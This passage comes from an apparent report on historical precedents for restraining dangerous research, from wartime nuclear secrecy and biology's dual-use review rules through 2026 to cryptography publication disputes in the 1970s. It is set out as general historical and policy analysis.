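| Chemical proof of plutonium | Early 1941 | Withheld until 1946 |

The most famous of the withheld results is the measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed very few. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that it absorbed too many, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggested that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

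Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, using German wartime reports and a computer reconstruction of Bothe's experiment. They found that his graphite really was unsuitable. It held about twice as much boron, a strong neutron absorber, as the least pure American graphite they examined, and nearly five times as much as the grade made for Fermi's first reactor. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

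Purity had been a problem in America too. Fermi's 1940 figure was close to the modern one, almost certainly by accident, and a repeat measurement in 1942 was about 60 per cent higher. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a large manufacturer to process it. Germany's best graphite maker had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, about three months before Fermi's measurement.

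This greatly weakens the claim that secrecy misled the Germans. If Fermi had published, they might have looked harder for pure graphite, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. They also had no plan for a wartime bomb that a reactor could have helped them build. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, summarises the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists did not believe anyone could develop nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium may have been more valuable, though its effect is just as hard to demonstrate.

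### Silence and spies

The Soviet Union had learned a lot from published atomic research before journals stopped printing it. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged military work on atomic energy based on recent papers, "most of them published abroad". David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, gives another example in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published a paper on calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate in 1941 that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, but the German invasion prevented their paper from being published. Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same method to reach a similar conclusion in Britain.

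A complete halt to publication in a busy field is hard to hide from anyone who reads its journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that British, American and German physicists had published nothing on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Flyorov's letter was not decisive, however. A British report concluding that a bomb was possible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but the Soviet leadership did not act on it. The Germans were advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after receiving information about German work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later gave the Soviet Union a rather detailed description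 of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of that design. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists would have succeeded without the spies, but more slowly. The secrecy that began in 1940 may have delayed the Soviet bomb, but espionage made up for much of the delay.

### From custom to law

In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print 18 letters and articles that physicists had withheld during the war, including the two that reported the discovery of plutonium. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes the correspondence, which shows how little the law restricted publication. Tate consulted Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, who favoured publication but worried about "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification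 committee, advised that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally required to ask permission. He still thought a prudent editor would seek advice, partly because of the Espionage Act. Many of the papers, including the two on plutonium, came out in April.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, and Tolman's advice no longer held. The Act created a category called Restricted Data for all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to release. Unlike other government secrets, Restricted Data doesn't need an official to classify it. It is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the law applies even to a physicist working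 alone at home. The maximum penalty for passing such data on with intent to harm the United States was death. A revision in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but kept the category.

The government tested this power against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had developed a theory of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication while the case continued. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He preferred to risk wrongly restraining the press because wrongly allowing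 publication could lead to nuclear war.

The injunction lasted less than six months. Opponents of the case found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, gave his own account of how the weapon works. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may treat a private citizen's own deductions as born secret. By going to court, the government also signaled to foreign readers that Morland's guesses were worth taking seriously, much as the disappearance of fission papers from journals had alerted Flyorov.

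### The movement to control the bomb

From his professors, Zunger mostly remembered a different tradition, that of scientists campaigning over how governments use the bomb. It began before Hiroshima. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago contributed to the Franck Report, named after James Franck, another veteran of Haber's gas units. The report called for a demonstration of the bomb before any military use. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), four leading physicists advising the government, including Fermi and Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the proposal and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

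Szilard then organised a petition to Truman. Between 65 and 150 people signed its various drafts, but it never reached him. Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists should not meddle in politics. The project's secrecy rules made moral objection harder by keeping many people at the other sites from knowing that they were building a bomb, so they could not have signed.

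After the war these efforts became a movement. Groups from the project's sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in late 1945, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy, but Congress, alarmed by news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, added the strict secrecy rules to the same Act. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, and in 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, had left Los Alamos late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. The Pugwash meetings gave Soviet and American scientists a channel for discussing arms control and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

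These campaigners did not ask physicists to stop publishing. Szilard himself, like Teller, later argued for openness. When he could not get permission to send Stalin a private letter about easing US–Soviet relations, he published it as an article.

The campaign also did not leave the weapons laboratories short of staff. A few scientists, such as the mathematician Norbert Wiener, refused military work, but the United States was still able to open a second weapons laboratory in 1952, at Livermore in California. Senior scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, had opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead. According to Holloway's figures, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to over 20,000 in 1960.

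Soviet physicists drew nearly the opposite lesson from Hiroshima to the one Zunger's argument implies. Holloway reports that they felt less responsible for the bomb because the Americans had already built and used one. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, began to have doubts only in 1955, when they saw the effects of their own hydrogen bomb. Kurchatov moved to research on fusion power. Sakharov campaigned against testing but continued to design weapons until 1968.

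### Material and skill

To make an atomic bomb, a country needs fissile material, which is either uranium with a high concentration of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it takes a large and difficult industrial effort. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted from highly radioactive fuel. Fissile material is the standard example of a material bottleneck, a scarce physical input without which nobody can use their knowledge of a weapon to build one.

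According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Livermore laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics to design a bomb using only unclassified information. They worked from May 1964 to April 1967. According to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive, they worked part-time and produced a workable design in about three years. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) cites press accounts, based on interviews with the participants, that such a bomb would have had about the explosive force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Officials have withheld much of the final report, including its list of the public sources that the physicists read.

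The experiment did not prove that the design would have worked, because nobody built it. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8* (2012), suspected that the result would have been different with three physicists who had more relevant experience. He also called designing a bomb on paper nothing compared with producing the fissile material and assembling the device without being killed. If three beginners could get as far as they did by 1967, something other than secrecy about basic design kept most countries from having a bomb.

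In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if testing and design stopped for long enough, the skill could die out and nuclear weapons would be, in an important sense, uninvented. American weapons designers told them that determining whether a design will work takes judgement as well as equations and computer programs. Designers acquire that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turn out. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes and found that countries generally took at least as long as the original American project to build a bomb, even when they had help from spies or veterans of that project. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952.

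The designers' testimony is persuasive evidence that sophisticated weapons require tacit knowledge. The slow pace of national programmes is weaker evidence, because a shortage of fissile material could explain much of the delay. When Stalin made the bomb his top priority in August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It later had to shut its first plutonium production reactor for a year, and it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that a crude design requires less skill passed on by experienced designers than a modern one does. Tacit knowledge still matters in making fissile material, where Soviet engineers had much of their trouble.

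Controls on material have failed as well, especially when aimed at the wrong stage. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to buy up the world's uranium ore and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 per cent of the uranium and thorium supply. But uranium is not especially rare. The Soviet Union found large deposits in East Germany, and by 1951 it had about 200,000 people mining in Eastern Europe. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and the plants that process it, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe have since studied the plan for lessons about AI.

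Later controls concentrated on the difficult steps after mining. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks how much fissile material its members hold. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept those checks on all their nuclear material. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test showed the weakness of relying on promises, and exporting countries then agreed on stricter rules among themselves. The controls helped slow the spread of the bomb because governments still needed fissile material, however much they learned from reading, but alliances and domestic politics also held countries back.

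Secrecy remained useful where it protected methods of producing fissile material. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme.

### Physics and the five questions

Physicists imposed the first restraint on themselves, so physics is a better precedent than chemistry for a norm that researchers create. But they managed this only after the war in Europe had begun, and the state took over within a few years. Toby Ord, who has drawn lessons for AI from the bomb, could fairly cite Breit's committee as proof that voluntary review is possible, but not that it can last in peacetime.

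Physicists restricted publication but not research. Szilard withheld his reactor paper while pressing the American government to pay for reactor experiments. The censorship was meant to deny Germany a weapon while the United States investigated building one, so it is a poor precedent for agreeing not to study a dangerous question. Later legal controls covered both information and material.

By the 1960s, a would-be bomb-maker could learn a substantial part of the design from published work, but would still have needed to obtain the fissile material. Few fields have such a large gap between knowing how to build something and being able to build it, so anyone who cites nuclear history to support openness or secrecy in another field needs to consider whether that field has a similar gap.

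Physicists quickly rediscovered each other's results. Groups in Paris and at Columbia detected the neutrons from fission within days of each other. Turner predicted plutonium's usefulness in May 1940, and the Smyth Report records that the British physicist John Cockcroft recommended investigating it that December. Keeping a paper secret could therefore delay others by months, perhaps a year or two. That delay was useful in a war that people expected to end within a few years, but much less so afterwards.

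Publication did almost nothing for physical defence, because no one could use a paper on fission to protect a city, but it did help people argue about policy. The American government released the Smyth Report within days of the bombings. That autumn, scientists who had been forbidden to discuss their work could cite this public document when they told Congress who should control atomic energy.

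## How biology came to review dangerous research, 1974–2026

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They did this in peacetime and sought to pause experiments, whereas physicists had organised their own restraint only during a war and had held back papers. The review system that some people now want machine learning to copy began with this letter, although most of it dates from after 2001 and deals with a danger that Berg and his colleagues set aside.

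### Asilomar

In 1971 Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object. By 1974 new techniques had made such experiments much easier, so one laboratory's caution no longer made much difference. The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have kept to it for the seven months until they met.

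About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, recounts that they decided to continue recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines. The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into rules for its grant holders. Universities set up biosafety committees to apply them.

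The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda to concentrate the discussion on accidents. A 1972 treaty banning such weapons may have made the subject seem less urgent, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was setting up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons. Weakened bacteria and sealed rooms help protect the public from accidents, but they do little to stop a scientist from releasing an organism deliberately.

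NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than Berg's group had feared. The pause had been fairly easy to accept because it lasted only months and researchers expected to resume their work. A single agency could then enforce the rules that replaced it by withholding funding. Those guidelines had lasted nearly 50 years when, in August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy on all biohazards that would also cut paperwork for low-risk research.

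### The Fink Report and its seven experiments

Events in 2001 and 2002 renewed concern about deliberate misuse. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus much deadlier. Someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. A group in New York then assembled poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

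The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider what biologists should do. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), identified seven kinds of experiment that experts ought to discuss before anyone carried them out. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
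- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted university biosafety committees to review these experiments first and send hard cases to a national committee at NIH. It preferred to leave decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also asked for a permanent expert board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members came from science and security. NSABB could advise but had no power to stop an experiment or a paper.

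In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) calls the Fink Report "excellent yet neglected". Its categories have lasted better than the institutions around them, and he points out that most reappear in the 2026 American policy.

The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was an Army scientist who worked with anthrax as part of his job, so reviewing proposals or manuscripts would probably not have stopped him. Controls on materials and people are better suited to that risk. After the attacks, Congress strengthened the Select Agent Program, under which laboratories must register before they hold listed pathogens and the FBI screens the staff who handle them.

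### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 avian influenza. Each group had altered a virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely spread between people. It had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, though mild cases may have gone uncounted.

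NSABB saw the papers only after both groups had finished the work. In November it unanimously advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health workers who had a good reason to see them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year.

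A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended largely by influenza researchers, favoured full publication. By the time NSABB met again at the end of March, Fouchier had revised his paper to make clear that his virus spread less readily than many people had assumed, and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Security officials had also briefed the board in private. Officials had been unable to make the plan for selective sharing work under export and freedom-of-information law, so the board could no longer recommend that compromise with much confidence. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

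Some members were unhappy with how this happened. Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, said that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded the recommendation to withhold the mutations. His account describes the outcome fairly but omits the board's own change of mind.

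The Dutch government had more power than NSABB and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. It granted one in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside two years later without deciding whether export law can cover a scientific paper. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) offer Fouchier's case as a guide for researchers in language technology, but note that algorithms are unlikely to be fatal in the way a virus is.

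The dispute over the benefits has never ended. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, defended the research in the *Washington Post* in December 2011 with two other senior officials. They thought it would help the world stay ahead of a natural pandemic. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that the experiments could never have predicted the next pandemic, and that a coronavirus caused it. He writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such work, and one pandemic is weak evidence about the value of influenza research in general. His complaint that nobody weighed the risks and benefits beforehand is stronger, since the government commissioned a large formal analysis only after the dispute had started.

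By the time NSABB gave its first advice, two laboratories had the results and Fouchier had already described his at a conference, so prepublication review could protect very little. Breit's committee worked under much easier conditions in 1940, when the reviewers knew nearly everyone in the field and the war gave authors a reason to cooperate.

### A project under the rules of 2012 to 2017

The government responded by moving review to an earlier stage. On 29 March 2012, the day the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity began its second meeting on H5N1, the government issued a policy telling federal agencies to check the research they funded for "dual use research of concern". A second policy, which took effect in September 2015, made universities responsible for identifying such research. After several laboratory accidents at federal agencies in 2014, the government also stopped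 new funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted this pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted another layer of review for the most dangerous proposals.

Suppose that a virologist at an American university asked NIH in 2018 to fund a study of how a dangerous avian influenza virus might adapt to mammals. The proposal would have gone through these steps:

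1. The virologist checked a list of 15 agents and toxins. Highly pathogenic avian influenza was on it, along with smallpox, Ebola and others.
2. She checked seven categories of experiment, which were close to Fink's. Changing the range of species that a virus can infect was one of them, so she reported the project to her university.
3. A university committee of at least five people decided whether the work met the definition of DURC. It had 30 days to tell the funder the result of its review.
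4. If the work was DURC, the university had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risks. The plan might change the experiments, add laboratory precautions, or settle in advance how to communicate the results. NIH had to approve it, and the committee reviewed it every year.
5. NIH also asked whether it could reasonably expect the work to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This means, roughly, a microbe likely to spread widely and kill many people, which someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. If so, NIH sent the proposal to a committee at HHS, which considered among other things whether a safer method could answer the same question.
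6. NIH decided whether to pay for the work, and on what conditions.

Small changes could exempt a project from most of this oversight. If the virologist had worked on a newly found bat coronavirus, the agent would not have been on the list, and only the HHS review could have applied. A company that took no federal money could have done the same influenza experiments without any of these steps. The 2015 rules did cover privately funded work on the 15 agents at institutions that received federal money for life-science research.

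Very few projects reached step five. By early 2023, after about five years, HHS had reviewed three. Universities mostly did not publish their decisions on DURC, so outsiders could not tell how many projects the committees had examined or changed.

In March 2023, NSABB itself criticised the system. According to Atanda and colleagues' summary, the board concluded that the policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant work, involved investigators too late and gave the public too little information. It asked the government to widen the scope of review and publish faster, clearer guidance. A low count could mean that dangerous projects are rare or that the rules miss them. NSABB's criticism makes the second explanation more likely, although the board did not measure how much dangerous work had escaped review.

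Self-reporting was a particular weakness. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in January 2023 that HHS had not made clear which results a researcher could "reasonably" anticipate. Researchers who wanted to avoid delay therefore had an incentive to interpret the standard narrowly. In October 2022, NIH officials learned from a preprint that a Boston University team had altered the virus that causes COVID-19, and said the university should have consulted them. The university replied that it did not need to because NIH had not funded the experiments, and that its own biosafety committee had approved them.

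Private money and national borders caused further gaps. A Canadian team with funding from an American drug company built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA it had ordered, and published the work in 2018. Horsepox was not among the 15 agents, so the DURC rules would not have applied even if an American university had done the work with a federal grant.

### The policies of 2024 and 2026

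In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the earlier ones and gave institutions a year to prepare. It expanded the agent list to cover all the select agents and many other serious pathogens, and raised the number of experimental categories to nine. Work that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen went into a stricter class that also needed approval from the funding department. For computational research, the policy encouraged institutions to watch for models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but did not require them to review such models.

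The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order targeted changes that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. According to an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for other such work until a new policy was in place.

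The United States Government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and removed the agent list. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the test now depends on the possible consequences of the research. The ban covers projects that could cause serious harm to society and that are intended to produce, or carry a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes. The outcomes are largely the old DURC categories, and a footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

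Under the earlier rules, a university could identify a project as dangerous and then write a plan for doing it safely. Under the new ones, the government will not fund a project that meets the definition, and the independent body examines borderline proposals to make sure they fall outside it. Under the policy, a risk mitigation plan is "not a plan on how to allow" the forbidden work. The drafters still left room for judgement by asking reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm.

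Several provisions address the old complaints. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work not covered. A scientist whose project unexpectedly crosses the policy's threshold must stop and report it within 24 hours. Penalties include up to five years without federal life-science funding. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work funded by other sources. The policy only urges wholly private laboratories to adopt similar checks, and it acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law.

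The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and their editors could examine a worrying manuscript more closely than ordinary peer review does. An official US government summary says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would set up a group to monitor developments in AI but would not outright ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

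The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the definitions. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warned that ending these categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead of a ban. The worry is reasonable, because a vaccine developer may need an experiment on how a virus escapes immunity. But the society represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, and how much harm the policy does will depend on how strictly the review body interprets its threshold of "significant negative societal consequences", which nobody could know in 2026.

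The United States, the country that advocates most often cite as a model, withdrew its old rules before the new ones were fully working. In a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told grant holders that it was still working with others on implementation. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage, which ran out in mid-November, and 180 days in another, which run into January 2027. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes for researchers, still listed NIH's requirements under future developments. At the end of 2026, the policy was still not fully in effect, and research that NIH had already flagged remained paused.

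### Evidence that review prevents harm

Nobody has shown that DURC review prevented an attack or an outbreak. Such evidence would be hard to get even if the system worked well, because a prevented disaster leaves no record and most committees do not publish their decisions. Researchers would need data comparing similar projects with and without review, or at least records of what the committees changed, but for most of the period they have had neither.

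After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give extra scrutiny to papers that might be DURC. According to Imperiale in the National Academies proceedings, the committee has asked authors for changes but has never led to a rejection on safety or security grounds. Some of those changes may have removed a detail that would have helped someone misuse the research. But Imperiale thought that "the publication stage is way too late in the process", that many reviewers do not know what to look for, and that a determined author can simply try another journal. He also admitted that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined NSABB.

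Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public-health disaster in fifty years, and this record is sometimes used as evidence that review works. But the experiments also turned out to be safer than people had feared, so the guidelines may have prevented few accidents. They did give universities standing committees and a habit of asking questions before work started, which made later rules easier to introduce.

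It is equally hard to draw lessons from the H5N1 papers. No one is known to have used them to cause harm since 2012, which may mean that NSABB's first fears were too strong, that few people wanted to misuse the papers, or that those who did lacked the skill. None of these explanations would justify publishing every similar result in future.

### Biology and the five questions

Biologists first chose to restrict their own research, and their main funder kept the restrictions in place. Rules on misuse came later, mostly from government, after the anthrax letters and the H5N1 dispute put officials under pressure. In each case, the government's strongest means of enforcing restrictions was research funding. This worked reasonably well on universities but poorly on companies, so a field in which private firms do most of the expensive research would need a different means of enforcement.

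The system restricts experiments before they begin and controls who may hold certain pathogens, but it has little record of withholding papers. Biology is therefore a much better precedent for reviewing research plans early than for keeping results secret. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the National Academies workshop that researchers at his laboratory have clear guidance on doing research safely but less on releasing it.

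A would-be attacker can find genetic sequences and laboratory methods in published biology, but not the practised skill to grow and spread a pathogen, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts suggest. But no material in biology is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium, because organisms reproduce and companies sell DNA made to order. Imperiale argued that dangerous work has become cheaper and open to more people, and that this is a reason to reconsider openness as the default. Governments are now trying to control such work through the supply of DNA. According to Harvard Medical School, American researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting in July 2027.

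Researchers can rediscover a result quickly. Fouchier and Kawaoka independently reached similar findings in the same year, so withholding only one of their papers would have achieved little. In 2024 another group published work on the mutations that a cattle strain of H5N1 would need to favour human cells, and the argument over publication started again. Stopping an experiment for more than a few years would require agreement among the countries able to carry it out, but the American ban applies only to research that American agencies fund.

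Publication helps defence more in biology than it did in nuclear physics. Doctors and vaccine makers can use knowledge of a pathogen, and laboratories that track avian influenza check new samples for mutations that earlier experiments identified. But this help is slow and uncertain, because a new vaccine usually takes months or years to develop, and then someone has to make and distribute it and the public has to agree to take it.

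## Secrecy and refusal in computing before modern AI, 1947–2019

Computing has a longer history of restraint than Zunger's essay suggests. In 1947 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician whose ideas shaped the field, refused to share a paper with a missile maker. In the 1980s American cryptographers sent manuscripts to the National Security Agency for review, roughly as physicists had sent theirs to Breit. Little of this restraint remained by 2000, and the reasons for its decline help show what machine learning could copy from it.

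### Wiener's refusal

During the Second World War Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on predicting where an aircraft would fly so that gunners could hit it. A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war, to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed.

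Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener (1947) argued in *A Scientist Rebels* that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

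Wiener also disliked official secrecy. He warned that if the wartime limits on talking to colleagues continued in peacetime, scientists would stop taking responsibility for their work and science would eventually die. "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate," he wrote. He wanted each scientist to decide what to share, but that would have required scientists to judge weapons they might not understand. Wiener's own judgement of guided missiles was too sweeping, since the American army was already developing some to shoot down bombers.

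Wiener admitted that his refusal was a formality, because the company could get the paper from the government. In 1949 his main wartime report, very likely the paper in question, came out as a book. He had hoped that other scientists would read his letter and make their own decisions, but the armed forces had little trouble finding people to build computers and missiles over the next thirty years.

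### The warning letter of 1977

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the United States, the agency responsible was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it.

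Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method the following year, now called RSA. It uses the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is very hard. The mathematician Susan Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, set out the steps, which also work with tiny numbers:

1. The recipient chooses two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
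2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 × 10 = 20. She then picks a number that shares no factor with 20, say 3, and publishes 33 and 3.
3. The sender turns the message into a number, say 4. He raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. The recipient needs a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. That number is 7. She raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the message.

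An eavesdropper who can factor 33 can work out the 7 and read the message. In the early 1980s, nobody could factor the product of two 50-digit primes in a reasonable time. Publishing RSA therefore did not expose anyone's messages, though a fast way to factor large numbers would have exposed every message encrypted with it.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking arms export law, which covered encryption. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, NSA director Admiral Bobby Inman denied that the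 agency had tried to suppress research. He cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice in a memo, which Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in the university's alumni magazine. He conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful to the Allies in the war, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that without it computers might make police-state surveillance possible. He had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not say which topics to avoid. It is hard to see how researchers could have developed a norm of restraint without that guidance.

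Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court, but that "we can't go to jail for you". Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, first insisted on giving their own papers, then talked to their families and agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. On legal advice, Rivest stopped mailing out the RSA report from MIT, but he later resumed. In total, 7,000 people wrote in for copies. The government did not prosecute anyone.

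### Patents and grants

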